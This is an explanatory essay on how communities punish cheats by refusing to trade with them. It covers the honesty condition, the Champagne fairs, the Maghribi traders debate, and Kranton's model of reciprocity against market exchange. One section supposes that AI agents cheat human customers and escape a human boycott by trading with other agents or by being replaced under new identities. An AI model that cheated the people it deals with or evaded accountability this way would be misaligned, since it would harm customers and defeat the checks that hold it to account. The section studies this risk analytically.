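# Can humans still punish by refusing to trade if AI agents can trade with each other?

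## How does refusing to trade with a cheat keep people honest?

Community enforcement keeps people honest through the reactions of a whole group, not just those of the person cheated. The group usually punishes by exclusion, or ostracism, which means that members refuse to trade with someone who has cheated one of them. This matters most where courts are weak, far away or too expensive for the sums at stake. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, gives examples of such informal enforcement from Kenyan villages, Peruvian shantytowns and eBay.

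*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) describes the fairs of Champagne, which were central to European trade in the 12th and 13th centuries. Merchants brought samples, often without enough stock to meet demand, so they sold promises to deliver goods of the same quality later. Suppose a buyer pays today for cloth that the seller will deliver in spring. Once the fair is over, nobody can seize the seller or his goods, so he needs some other reason to deliver. The threat of exclusion from future trade gives him one.

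A trader who will never deal with his partner again has no selfish reason to be honest. Milgrom and colleagues treat the sale as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other side does. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If they play only once, both cheat, so in practice a sensible buyer keeps his money and the sale never happens.

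When the same people trade repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time, so a seller who cheats risks losing the buyer's future business. How much that loss matters to the seller depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much next period's income is worth relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a coin next period is worth nine tenths of a coin today. If the buyer is a regular customer and δ is high, his threat to go elsewhere may be enough to keep the seller honest. Economists call it bilateral punishment when only the victim stops dealing with the cheat.

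Many buyers are not regular customers. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) begins with Alice, who has to trade with a stranger, Bob, and will probably never meet him again. She can threaten to stop trading with him, but he loses nothing if she does. So she looks for news of how he treated other people, and Bob knows that his future partners may hear how he treats her. His reputation, which is what others know of his past conduct, gives him a reason to be honest with her even if they never meet again.

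Under multilateral punishment, every member of a group refuses to deal with anyone who has cheated any member. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) is a classic formal treatment of the idea. Milgrom and colleagues prove a version for traders who change partners constantly. They show that honest trade can sustain itself even if no pair ever meets twice, provided that each trader knows whether the next partner broke the rules last time and that δ, the weight traders give to future payoffs, is high enough. Avner Greif has argued that the Maghribi traders, a group of medieval merchants, policed one another by collective ostracism, but Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, find no evidence that their coalition existed.

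### The honesty condition

Three quantities, together with δ, determine how large the reward for honesty must be. Let W be what the cloth seller earns each period by dealing honestly; for someone who handles other people's goods, W is a wage. Let α be what he gets in the period when he cheats. Let w̄ be his outside option, which is what he can earn per period once the group stops dealing with him, perhaps by farming or by selling to people who have never heard of him.

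An honest trader earns W now, W next period and so on without end. Seen from today, next period's income counts as δW and the income after that as δ²W, so honest dealing is worth

W + δW + δ²W + … = W/(1−δ).

(To see why, call the total S. It consists of W today plus δ times the same stream starting next period, so S = W + δS, and solving for S gives the result.)

A trader who cheats earns α today. From the next period on he is out, and he earns w̄ per period for good. Cheating is therefore worth

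α + δw̄/(1−δ).

Honesty pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) leaves the honesty condition:

W ≥ (1−δ)α + δw̄.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prize for cheating and an outcast's income. When δ is close to 1, nearly all the weight is on the outcast's income.

If δ = 0.9, α = 20 and w̄ = 2, the required wage is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. At that wage, the trader is indifferent between honesty, which is worth 38, and cheating, which is worth 20 now plus 18 from his outside work afterwards. At 3.5 he cheats, because honesty is then worth only 35. A less patient trader, with δ = 0.5, must be paid 11 to stay honest.

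Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, points out that in most models of this kind the effective discount factor, δ, is the product of how much a person cares about the next period and how likely he is to still be in the game when it comes. A merchant about to retire therefore has a low δ even if he is patient.

With the same numbers, a lone victim can do little to deter cheating. Suppose the trader has twenty customers and serves them in turn, one per period, at 3.8 each time. He cheats one of them, and only that customer drops him. He then loses 1.8 (3.8 minus his outside option of 2) once every twenty periods, starting twenty periods from now. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth about 0.25 today, while cheating brought him 16.2 more than honest work would have. If only the victim punished him, customers would have to pay him about 17.8 a period to keep him honest, which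 is most of what he could steal, whereas 3.8 is enough if all twenty drop him at once.

The condition is a special case of a general one in Wolitzky's survey, where the one-off gain from cheating must not exceed the discounted value of what the cheat loses afterwards. In the present symbols:

α − W ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (W − w̄).

If everyone sees everything, a thousand traders can in principle police one another as well as ten can. Wolitzky thinks the assumption that everyone sees everything is strong for a small group and extreme for a large one.

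### What a group needs for the threat to work

The arithmetic above holds only if the group's threat is real. This requires that news of cheating spreads, members agree on what counts as cheating, each member has a reason to join the boycott, and the excluded trader has no good alternative.

Traders can refuse to deal with a cheat only if they learn of the cheating. Milgrom and colleagues show that if traders never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past, cheating at every opportunity is the only stable outcome. Patchy news raises the wage needed to keep people honest. If word of the cheating gets out only half the time, and a cheat who isn't found out goes on earning W, the same calculation raises the required wage in the example from 3.8 to about 5.3.

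Medieval merchants relied on private judges under the Law Merchant, a commercial code that traders developed for themselves. In Milgrom and colleagues' model of this system, a trader can pay the judge before a sale to learn whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. Nobody forces a cheat to pay a judgment, but no honest trader will deal with him while it remains unpaid, so paying is usually cheaper. In one of their cases, cheating brings seven times the honest profit, each enquiry costs a third of that honest profit, and half of any settlement is lost before it reaches the victim. Honest trade still survives if traders value profit in the next period at least 90% as much as profit now (a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.9).

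Kandori found that a community can, in theory, keep its members honest even if each knows only what happened in their own trades. Through a mechanism called contagion, a trader who is cheated starts cheating everyone, the next victims do the same, and the fear of a general collapse deters people from cheating in the first place. This is unlikely to describe real markets, because Heller and Mohlin prove that the mechanism breaks down once a small fraction of people follow fixed habits regardless of what would benefit them, and any large population will contain some of those people.

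Traders can also erase the signs of their own misconduct. Pei's motivating example is the review site Yelp, where restaurants sometimes bribe customers to remove bad reviews. Pei shows that when traders can do this, those who expect to stay in the market long enough will almost never cooperate, because a bad act never has to worsen their prospects. This reverses the usual lesson that traders behave better when they expect to stay longer.

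Besides hearing news of past deals, traders must agree on what counts as cheating, because honest merchants have disputes too. Cloth arrives late, or is slightly coarser than the sample, and each party blames the other. Heller and Mohlin study a market in which outsiders can see that a past deal ended in conflict but not who was at fault. Honest dealing survives there only if the cheat's gain is less than half of the victim's loss. When the gain is larger, deterring cheats requires future partners to turn, at least half the time, on anyone with a conflict on record. Unless a judge assigns blame, the innocent party has the same record as the guilty one, so distrust spreads from deal to deal until almost nobody is honest.

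People may have little reason to boycott a cheat or report one. A boycotter gives up a profitable sale, and a victim who has already lost money gains little by spending more to document the fact. Milgrom and colleagues' solution is a second-order sanction, which punishes those who keep dealing with an excluded party. A merchant who fails to take part in a boycott becomes a target himself. Reporting a cheat can also invite retaliation. Wolitzky cites research on eBay sales in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings shortly after the buyer's, especially when both were negative, so a cheated buyer had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay moved to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

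Members may also be unable to put pressure on one another. Miguel and Gugerty read the minutes of school committees in western Kenya and found that ethnically mixed areas had fewer sanctions against parents who had not paid their fees, and worse-funded schools. They argue that people can put pressure only on members of their own group. Wolitzky, reviewing the study, objects that their formal model assumes this rather than deriving it, but experiments in Uganda also suggest it.

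The last requirement concerns w̄, what a cheat can earn elsewhere. An excluded cheat loses only the difference between W and w̄, so the wage needed to keep people honest rises with w̄. Sometimes a cheat can return to the same market under a new name. An eBay seller with a ruined rating, for example, can quit and register again, so a cheat's prospects never fall below a newcomer's. Friedman and Resnick, whose analysis Wolitzky summarises, show that a market can deter this by making newcomers trade on poor terms until they have a record, though this also burdens honest newcomers.

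### AI agents and the question they raise

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that carries out tasks, including buying and selling, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and normally owns what the agent earns. *The Agent Economy* (2026) is one proposal for agents without operators, which would hold their own digital wallets and have identities independent of any human. In an AI-to-AI market, AI agents are both the buyers and the sellers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a set of linked markets of this kind and argues that they can't be completely sealed off from the human economy and still have value. It uses "permeability" to mean how freely effects pass between the two economies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI systems were beginning to interact with one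 another on their own, and listed the difficulty of forming trust and reputation as a risk both among AI systems and between them and people.

If an AI agent in the cloth seller's place cheats a human customer, the human customers could agree to stop trading with it. If humans are its only customers, it would then earn little, and that prospect may keep the agent, or its operator, honest. If it can sell the same services to other AI agents, w̄ may be close to W, and the threat would deter much less cheating. The question is whether an agent excluded by humans can earn enough from other AI agents to make the exclusion ineffective.

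Hardly anyone has directly studied whether an AI agent can escape a boycott by people. The closest experiments test punishment among AI agents. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace of 18 AI agents over 200 rounds under several sets of rules. Under one set, an agent can spend 1 unit of its own to destroy 3 of another's. Under another, it can pay 1 unit to file a complaint, and if an adjudicator finds the accused guilty based on the public ledger, the adjudicator imposes a penalty of 5 and awards the victim 3. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a review of such work, reports that a mediator guaranteeing both sides of a trade did better than either of these rules.

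*Tempting the Agent* (2026) comes closer. It describes an AI agent that sells services, collects ratings and may hire other agents, and warns that whoever controls a misbehaving agent can easily abandon and replace it. This is like the eBay seller taking a new name, but automation makes it easier. Replacing an agent is different from moving to another set of customers, though both raise w̄. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also questions whether AI agents care about money or reputation. If they don't, the income that matters may be the operator's. Any answer has to combine the theory of exclusion with separate evidence on what AI agents buy, sell and earn, and applying the theory to that evidence is an inference.

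## Why did cheats among the Maghribi traders not simply work for outsiders?

The Maghribi traders are the best-known historical example of a community punishing cheats by refusing to trade with them. Edwards and Ogilvie note that the World Bank's 2002 *World Development Report* opens with them. They were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt), and by the eleventh century they traded across the whole Muslim Mediterranean. Nearly everything historians know about them comes from the Cairo geniza, a room in a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The papers include hundreds of business letters, at least four fifths of them written by Maghribi traders.

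A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell pepper in Palermo could sail with it or send it to an overseas agent, a trader who handled other merchants' goods abroad. The overseas agent unloaded the ship, paid the customs and bribes, and decided when to sell, to whom and for how much. The agent could also report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that the Maghribis dealt with this problem by forming what he called a coalition, whose members hired one another and jointly punished anyone who cheated one of them.

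One of Greif's examples is Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem. According to Greif, word spread in 1055 that Abun had embezzled money from another Maghribi, and merchants as far away as Sicily refused to deal with him until he had compensated his victim. The main evidence is a letter from Abun to Hayyim ben Ammar, in Alexandria. Abun complains that Hayyim is ashamed to receive his letters and that Nahray ben Nissim, the most important Maghribi merchant in Fustat, does not answer them. He also complains that when he greets people in Jerusalem, they reply by telling him how much he owes. The sum they mentioned had grown from 100 dinars to 1,000. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) responds to his critics by quoting another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody "in these lands" would join him in a trading venture.

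The Maghribis lived among Muslim merchants who had no part in such quarrels, and the two groups got on well enough to do business. If Abun could have earned as much from those merchants, the boycott would have done him little harm. Greif's explanation of why he couldn't starts with the wage that keeps an overseas agent honest.

### What an overseas agent had to lose

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, turned the argument into a model, which Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates in a simpler form. There are more overseas agents than merchants, so some are always out of work. In each period a merchant hires one overseas agent at a wage W. An honest agent keeps W and hands over the rest, while a cheat keeps α and leaves the merchant with nothing. The merchant then decides whether to keep him on. With probability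 τ, however, the two must part regardless of what either has done, perhaps because trade has shifted elsewhere or the merchant has gone bankrupt. Greif calls this forced separation. An unemployed overseas agent with a clean record finds a new merchant with probability h_h per period, and a known cheat finds one with probability h_c. Until then, each earns the outside option, w̄.

The honesty condition in the previous section leaves out forced separation (τ = 0) and assumes that nobody rehires a cheat (h_c = 0). Once separation is possible, an overseas agent also has to think about his next search for work. Let V be the value to him of having a job, and U the value of looking for one with a clean record. Then

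V = W + δ[(1−τ)V + τU]

U = h_h V + (1−h_h)(w̄ + δU).

The first line adds today's wage to the discounted value of next period, when he will either still have the job or be looking for another. The second line covers a search, which either succeeds at once or leaves him with w̄ for a period before he tries again. If nobody rehires a cheat, cheating is worth α + δw̄/(1−δ), as before, and the merchant has to set W high enough for V to match that.

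Suppose there are 100 merchants and 110 overseas agents, and one pair in ten separates each period. The ten agents who lose their jobs join the ten who had none, so twenty agents compete for ten jobs and h_h is 0.5. With the earlier figures (δ = 0.9, α = 20 and w̄ = 2), cheating is worth 38, and V reaches that amount at a wage of about 3.95.

Greif shows that this wage rises with both w̄ and h_c. If w̄ doubles to 4, the merchant in the example must pay about 5.73. Now leave w̄ at 2, but suppose that a known cheat finds a new employer one period in ten, and cheats him too. The wage that keeps other overseas agents honest is then about 5.70. If he finds one a quarter of the time, it is about 8.33, and if he finds work as easily as anyone else, it is about 12.71. (These figures illustrate the model and are not medieval prices.)

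Forced separation also gives merchants a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose a merchant considers hiring a known cheat whom no one else will hire. If a bankruptcy ends the job, an honest overseas agent has an even chance of finding a new one immediately, while the cheat goes back to earning 2 a period for good. The cheat therefore gains less from behaving well, so the merchant would have to pay him about 5.42 to keep him honest, against 3.95 for an agent with a clean record. This holds even if the cheat is by nature no worse than anyone else. He costs more to hire because other merchants shun him, and the higher wage gives each merchant a reason to keep shunning him.

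This depends on what merchants expect of each other. Greif calls the expectation that everyone will shun a cheat a "collectivist belief". If merchants expect only the victim to react, they can hire a past cheat for the same wage as anyone else and have no reason to avoid him. The wages are also equal if τ is zero, and merchants would then join the boycott only because they were indifferent between hiring a cheat and hiring someone else.

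Harbord found a gap in the argument. Replacing a cheat takes the victim time and money. If no other merchant can see what happened, the cheat will work as honestly from then on as any replacement would at the same wage, so the victim does better to say nothing and keep him. Overseas agents would foresee this, and all of them would cheat. Harbord doubts that Maghribi merchants could watch each other's overseas agents, since the merchants sometimes kept their affairs secret. In one letter, a trader tells his correspondent who owns a consignment and adds that nobody else knows.

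His solution is to exclude a cheat until he has compensated his victim, which gives the victim something to gain by exposing him. In Harbord's version of the model, the cheat pays at once and keeps his job, and the wage that keeps people honest is the same as in Greif's. The payment is α − W, or about 16 in the example. If w̄ is 4, the payment falls to about 14.3, because exclusion is then less of a threat.

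Compensation creates another problem, since a merchant can profit by falsely accusing an honest trader. Harbord assumes that if other traders catch a merchant lying, they may cheat him for one period without being punished. Greif reports a similar rule among the Maghribis, who did not punish a trader for cheating a cheat. In the example, if each period's trade brings in 25 before wages, false accusations are no longer profitable once at least 46% of them are discovered.

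### Why outsiders were a poor refuge

On Greif's account, the main obstacle was that merchants had to pay outsiders more. If a Maghribi merchant hired a non-member, other Maghribis were unlikely to hire that person later. The non-member therefore had less reason to protect his good name, and the merchant had to pay him more to keep him honest. The same reasoning applies to a Muslim merchant considering an expelled Maghribi. If Muslim merchants shunned cheats in their own group and all the numbers were the same, the merchant would have to pay a member of his own group 3.95 and the Maghribi 5.42, since the Maghribi could not expect a second job among them. The merchant would have reason to turn the Maghribi away even without knowing that he had ever cheated anyone.

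An outsider would also have struggled to find out how a Maghribi trader had behaved in the past. About 15% of the content of the merchants' letters concerns other traders' behaviour, according to a figure Greif takes from the historian Jessica Goldberg, and this news travelled between Maghribis. The lack of news between groups helped cheats by hiding their past from outsiders. But it also meant that a Maghribi couldn't use a good record to get work from outsiders, and that honest work for them did little for his reputation at home.

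An outsider also could not easily have a Maghribi punished. Harbord quotes Greif's 2006 book as saying that an insider "puts his own reputation on the line in accusing an agent". An outsider had no such reputation to lose, so the Maghribis had reason to ignore his complaints. Harbord's analysis gives another reason to distrust such complaints, though he does not apply it to outsiders. A false accusation can be profitable if victims receive compensation, and the penalty for lying does not affect a merchant who never hires Maghribis.

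Because the Maghribis ignored outsiders' complaints, even a Maghribi in good standing was expensive for an outsider to hire. He could cheat a Muslim merchant and then go back to working for Maghribis without being punished. With the same numbers, the Muslim merchant would have to pay him about 6.75 to keep him honest, more than he would have to pay an expelled cheat.

An expelled trader could also lose capital that wages from outsiders would not have replaced. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sample worked both as merchants and as overseas agents, compared with 21% in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. Other Maghribis held such a trader's goods and owed him money, and they could refuse to pay him if he was expelled.

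The argument about cost holds only if outside merchants prefer to hire people with a future in their own group. Greif does not say this, but it follows from his model. Where each merchant hires anyone and punishes only the agents who cheated him, a newcomer is no more expensive than a local. Greif describes Genoa as close to this case. Its merchants relied on courts and bilateral punishment, and they used outsiders far more than the Maghribis did. Between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3% of the value that went abroad through overseas agents. An expelled Maghribi would have had better prospects among such merchants than in another group like his own.

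Two of the disputes Greif discusses involve traders who found something else to do. In a case from 1085, the accused man had made a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants. In another, a merchant sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods, and the brother took up with an alchemist, who ran off leaving a large debt. Greif thinks the brother saw his future in alchemy. He takes both cases as support for his theory, because the men cheated when cheating was unusually profitable. The cases fit the honesty condition, but they are very little evidence. Cheats who left are also hard to find in the geniza, since most of the letters come from traders who stayed.

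### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They had Abun's letter translated in full, and he does not mention Sicily in it. Hayyim's family came from Palermo, but he was living in Alexandria, about 315 miles from Jerusalem. Only Nahray seems to have stopped writing, and he was doing business with Abun again within four years. They also find no sign of compensation in the letters Greif cites for it, which removes one of the cases Harbord's version relies on.

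Greif replies that Hayyim had brothers and brothers-in-law in Sicily and would surely have told them. That is plausible, but it is an inference, and Greif's original claim was about what merchants in Sicily did. His argument about the courts is stronger. Edwards and Ogilvie say that Abun was charged in a court of law, because he refers to what someone heard in the "court" of the head of the Jewish academy. The original word is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place, including a reception hall.

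Greif also accepts a suggestion that the missing money belonged to the estate of Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim was an injured party, and his coldness towards Abun is weak evidence of how uninvolved merchants behaved. The remaining evidence is Nahray's silence, the taunts in Jerusalem and Abun's own complaint that nobody would work with him. Goldberg, whom both sides cite, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones.

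In a case from about 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, a trader in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned against him and that his late father's debtors were withholding payment. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this to the law, because the hostility began when a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and a judge then ended the affair. Greif points out that the accuser had already gone to court several times without result, and had threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Both readings can be true, because the legal document made the accusation credible, but people withheld payment without a court order.

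In another of Greif's examples, Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold his partner's pepper cheaply, got a better price for his own and then shared the gain. Khalluf wanted to leave the partnership anyway, so Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the Maghribis. But Khalluf also told this partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said. As Edwards and Ogilvie note, Khalluf had heard bad reports about the partner and still joined him, which is hard to reconcile with a general boycott.

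Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled fast enough. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem who had been dead for a year. Greif answers that not every merchant has to hear of every offence, as long as each can make enquiries before he hires. The letters make this weaker requirement believable, although Edwards and Ogilvie also quote several traders who complain of false rumours.

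The second objection is that the Maghribis had working courts. Moshe Gil, who edited the letters, concluded that, with some exceptions, their business associations were based on deeds drawn up by a court. Traders had courts certify their accounts, and Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In his first rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif replied that most of the examples came from the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a court. In 2012 he counted only four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their overseas agents, none in a Muslim court, in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite.

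As Greif himself says, the small number of lawsuits could mean either that the courts were useless or that they worked so well that people rarely broke their agreements. His better evidence is that the Jewish courts awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments, and could not force a defendant to appear. In the 1085 case, the plaintiff had gone about ten years without accounts or money from his former partner. He lived in Alexandria but finally sued in Fustat because he had heard that the man was there.

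The disagreement most relevant to whether a cheat could find other work is over how often Maghribi traders worked with outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie cite Norman Stillman's description of one Maghribi merchant who had "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents", and S. D. Goitein's view that partnerships between Jews and Muslims were not exceptional. Greif went through their references and found six Muslim overseas agents and partners, or ten at most, among at least 550 associates, which is between 1.1% and 1.8%.

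Edwards and Ogilvie disagree with Greif partly because they count different things as business with outsiders. Maghribis regularly gave overland shipments to Muslim friends because they could not travel on the Sabbath. Edwards and Ogilvie count these shipments, while Greif excludes simple carrying jobs. Greif's comparison with Genoa is also uneven. The Maghribi percentage counts only Muslims as outsiders, not Jews from other groups, while one of his figures for Genoa, 33% in 1190–92, includes people from nearby towns. Genoa was probably more open to outsiders, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

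Both sides have changed their positions. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the Maghribis' main way of enforcing contracts. In their published article, according to Greif, they say that nobody can draw sensible conclusions about the legal system's relative importance. They also accept in that article that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, though without a clear membership.

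Greif now denies that he ever described the coalition as exclusive. Yet his 1989 definition, which Edwards and Ogilvie quote, said that "each coalition merchant will employ only member agents". In 2012 he treated hiring within the group as a prediction of the theory, with exceptions. On that later view, an expelled Maghribi could in principle work for outsiders, and the main obstacle was how much he would cost to hire.

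### What survives if the historians are right

If the Maghribis did rely on courts and regularly worked with Muslims, they would no longer be an example of exclusion alone sustaining long-distance trade, or of outsiders turning cheats away. A trader with regular Muslim partners could have worked for them after other Maghribis shut him out, so merchants would have needed the courts to keep him honest.

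The link between a cheat's outside option and the wage that keeps people honest would still hold, because it follows from the algebra whoever the traders were. A weaker form of collective punishment would also survive. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that Maghribis sometimes drew other traders into their disputes. They place this somewhere between bilateral and multilateral punishment, and compare it to the way American businessmen in the mid-twentieth century gossiped about bad suppliers at trade associations and country clubs. In Greif's model, a boycott that reaches only two or three towns leaves h_c, a cheat's chance of being rehired, well above zero, which raises the wage needed to keep people honest.

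Greif's reasons why outsiders avoided cheats also hold in theory, and none of them requires outsiders to disapprove of cheating. A merchant who could check a stranger's record, or take him to an effective court, would have much less reason to refuse to trade with him.

The two sides agree that doing a lot of business with outsiders weakens a group's boycott. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that if the boycott had been the only safeguard, the Maghribis could not have used non-members as partners. Greif writes that many relations with non-members "undermine the multilateral reputation mechanism". They disagree about how many such relations the Maghribis had.

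## What happens to the punishment when an outside market grows?

The honesty condition shows how much business an excluded trader can do with outsiders before the threat of a boycott stops keeping traders honest. The same calculation applies if the excluded trader and the outsiders are AI agents, as long as the excluded agent or its operator cares about income.

In the first numerical example, with δ = 0.9 and α = 20, the trader's wage could rise to whatever level would keep him honest. If the community can pay him at most 7 a period, because his work is worth no more than that, the honesty condition, W ≥ (1−δ)α + δw̄, becomes 7 ≥ 2 + 0.9w̄. This holds only while w̄, his income after exclusion, is below about 5.6.

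If outside work pays 6, the community would have to pay him 7.4 to keep him honest, which it can't afford. Honest work at 7 is worth 70 to him today, while cheating and then working outside is worth 20 + 54 = 74. Leaving without cheating is worth only 60. So he prefers staying to leaving, but he prefers cheating to both. As outside pay rises, the threat stops working before anyone wants to quit, so a community can't judge the threat's strength by counting the people who leave.

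To deter cheating, the wage must exceed outside income by at least (1−δ)/δ × (α − W), which is about 1.44 at δ = 0.9. A more patient trader (higher δ) needs a smaller margin. At δ = 0.99 the punishment still deters cheating when outside income is nearly 6.9, but at δ = 0.8 the limit is 3.75. The limit also falls when cheating brings in more. At δ = 0.9, it drops from 5.6 to 3.3 if cheating brings 40 instead of 20.

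Outside income usually depends on finding someone to trade with. If the excluded trader earns 8 in each period when he finds a partner and nothing otherwise, and his chance of finding one is p, then his outside option is worth 8p. The threat of exclusion fails once p passes about 0.69, although he would not leave voluntarily until p reached 0.875. Making partners easier to find can therefore stop the punishment from working, even if each outside deal pays no more than before.

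The limit is much lower if a new partner, once found, stays. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, consider people who can replace a lost partner with an equally good one, with the same chance p in each period of searching. Honesty survives only if the extra gain from cheating, divided by what an honest period is worth, is no more than

δ(1−p) / [1 − δ(1−p)].

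At δ = 0.9, the threat can deter cheating that gains up to 9 times an honest period's payoff, on top of that payoff, when nobody can find a new partner. That limit drops to about 0.8 times when the chance p of finding one is one half, and to about 0.1 times when p is nine tenths. It falls to zero as p approaches 1. In the running example, an honest period brings 7 and cheating brings 13 more, a ratio of about 1.86, so the threat fails once p passes about 0.28.

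### Outside work and rehiring

A cheat can also escape punishment without leaving the community, if some members hire him anyway. The chance of this is h_c, defined in the previous section. Outside work and rehiring both raise what he earns after cheating, but they need different remedies.

If he cheats again whenever a member hires him, and we ignore forced separation, his average income after exclusion is h_c α + (1−h_c)w̄, which replaces w̄ in the honesty condition. With a wage of 7 and outside work paying 2, the threat of exclusion fails once h_c passes about 0.20. If outside work pays 4, it fails at about 0.10, so a community with a better outside market can tolerate only about half as much hiring of cheats by its members.

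Members who rehire a known cheat weaken the threat less if they give him no chance to steal. If they pay him 7 on those terms and w̄ is 2, h_c can rise to about 0.71 before the threat fails. In this example, most of the harm from rehiring comes from the cheat's chance to cheat again.

Members of a group have a reason to break a boycott, since joining it means turning down a profitable deal. The usual theoretical solution is to punish members who break it, but the group must then also punish anyone who fails to punish them, and so on without end. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, finds this solution somewhat unsatisfactory. He gives more weight to experiments in which people punished antisocial behaviour even though doing so left them considerably worse off, and to the shared norms of small, close groups.

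Neither remedy is likely to do much about outside work. A second-order sanction cuts off trade with members who deal with a cheat, so it doesn't deter outsiders who never trade with the group. Outsiders also may not share the group's norms. An outside market can make members less loyal too, because a member who could earn nearly as much elsewhere loses less from a second-order sanction. This follows from applying the honesty condition to the duty to boycott, where the temptation is the profit from dealing with the cheat. Growth in the outside market may therefore raise both w̄ and h_c.

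### Favours between partners and trade between strangers

The examples so far take w̄ as given. In Kranton's (1996) model in *Reciprocal Exchange*, w̄ depends on how many people use the outside market. Some people trade in pairs who know each other well, and each does the other favours, expecting favours later. Everyone else buys and sells for money among strangers.

Each person makes one product and wants different things at different times. A partner is always available but can supply only one product. The market has every product, but buyers have to search for a seller. Making the product is also harder on some days than on others, so partners sometimes have to do each other favours when production is hard.

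In the market, buyers take money to places where people make the goods they want and look for a seller. Their chance of finding one rises with Kranton's measure of market thickness, μ, which is the share of the population that uses the market. If half the people in the market are buyers, the probability that a buyer or seller finds someone to trade with in a given round is 1 − e^(−μ/2). This is about 5% when a tenth of the population uses the market and about 39% when everyone does.

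A person who refuses a favour loses the partnership and has to start selling in the market. Let V_R be the value of the partnership and V_M the value of entering the market as a seller. The most costly favour, c, that partners can rely on each other to do then satisfies

c ≤ δ²V_R − δV_M,

where δ discounts half a period, because a period in Kranton's model has two rounds of trade. As the market thickens, V_M rises and c has to fall. Partners then turn each other down more often, which makes the partnership itself less valuable.

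If people care enough about variety, there is a critical market size beyond which partners can't rely on each other for any favour. At exactly that size, people in partnerships are still better off than people in the market. They are in the same position as the trader who would rather have 7 than 6 but whom nobody can trust at 7. But if partners are patient and one product is nearly as good as another, reciprocity can survive beside a market of any size.

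Kranton then assumes that newcomers choose whichever arrangement did better in the previous round. If the market starts above the critical size, newcomers join it, which makes finding someone to trade with easier, and eventually everyone uses it. If it starts below that size, newcomers form partnerships instead. The market shrinks, so strangers become harder to find and partners value each other more, until nobody uses the market.

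Either reciprocity or the market can prevail even when the other would be better. Reciprocity is more efficient when partners often want what the other makes, since the market then adds little except the trouble of searching. But a market that starts out large can still destroy it. Someone who refuses a favour and goes to the market instead makes the market larger, which weakens other people's partnerships, and has no reason to take that harm into account. A society can also remain stuck with personal favours when everyone would be better off buying from strangers.

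Kranton models bilateral punishment, in which only the disappointed partner punishes the cheat. Kranton suggests that a network would hold together better if its other members also punished the cheat. Such a boycott would take away more partnerships, but the cheat could still trade in the market. This market is unusually safe for a cheat because buyers pay on the spot and nobody has to trust the seller. If trade in the market depended on promises, Greif's reasons for outsiders to avoid a stranger would apply again.

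*Market and Non-Market Exchange and Market-Supporting Institutions* (Balmaceda, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion by dropping Kranton's assumption that each person trades either with a partner or in the market. In Balmaceda's model, people can do both, at a fixed cost for using the market, and a community permanently ostracises anyone who fails to return a favour. Members with plenty of resources already buy all they want in the market, so ostracism gives them no reason to trade more there, and the market does not weaken the punishment.

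People with middling resources have to divide them between neighbours and the market, so for them the market does displace some favours. Balmaceda finds that they are still better off, because they use the resources for something they value more. Better market institutions can even increase the exchange of favours in impatient communities with middling incomes. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more a trader can earn outside after exclusion than he was already earning there. If he was already trading there at full capacity, even a busy outside market does not soften the punishment, because he cannot earn more from it.

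### Cheating that spreads

In Kandori's contagion mechanism, each victim of a cheat starts to cheat everyone else. This requires neither records nor a boycott, so an outside market affects it differently. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) point out that it can work even if traders don't know whom they are dealing with.

Contagion can deter traders only if they are afraid to start a breakdown and willing to spread one that reaches them. The second requirement is hard to meet because a victim who keeps trading honestly slows a collapse that will hurt him too. Lecture notes from Northwestern University (2023) explain that a harsher breakdown makes people more afraid to start one but less willing to spread it. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Glenn Ellison solved this by moderating the punishment with a public random signal that sometimes returns the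 whole community to honesty. Both requirements then hold if δ is high enough. Ellison also found that the arrangement can still work with a small amount of noise.

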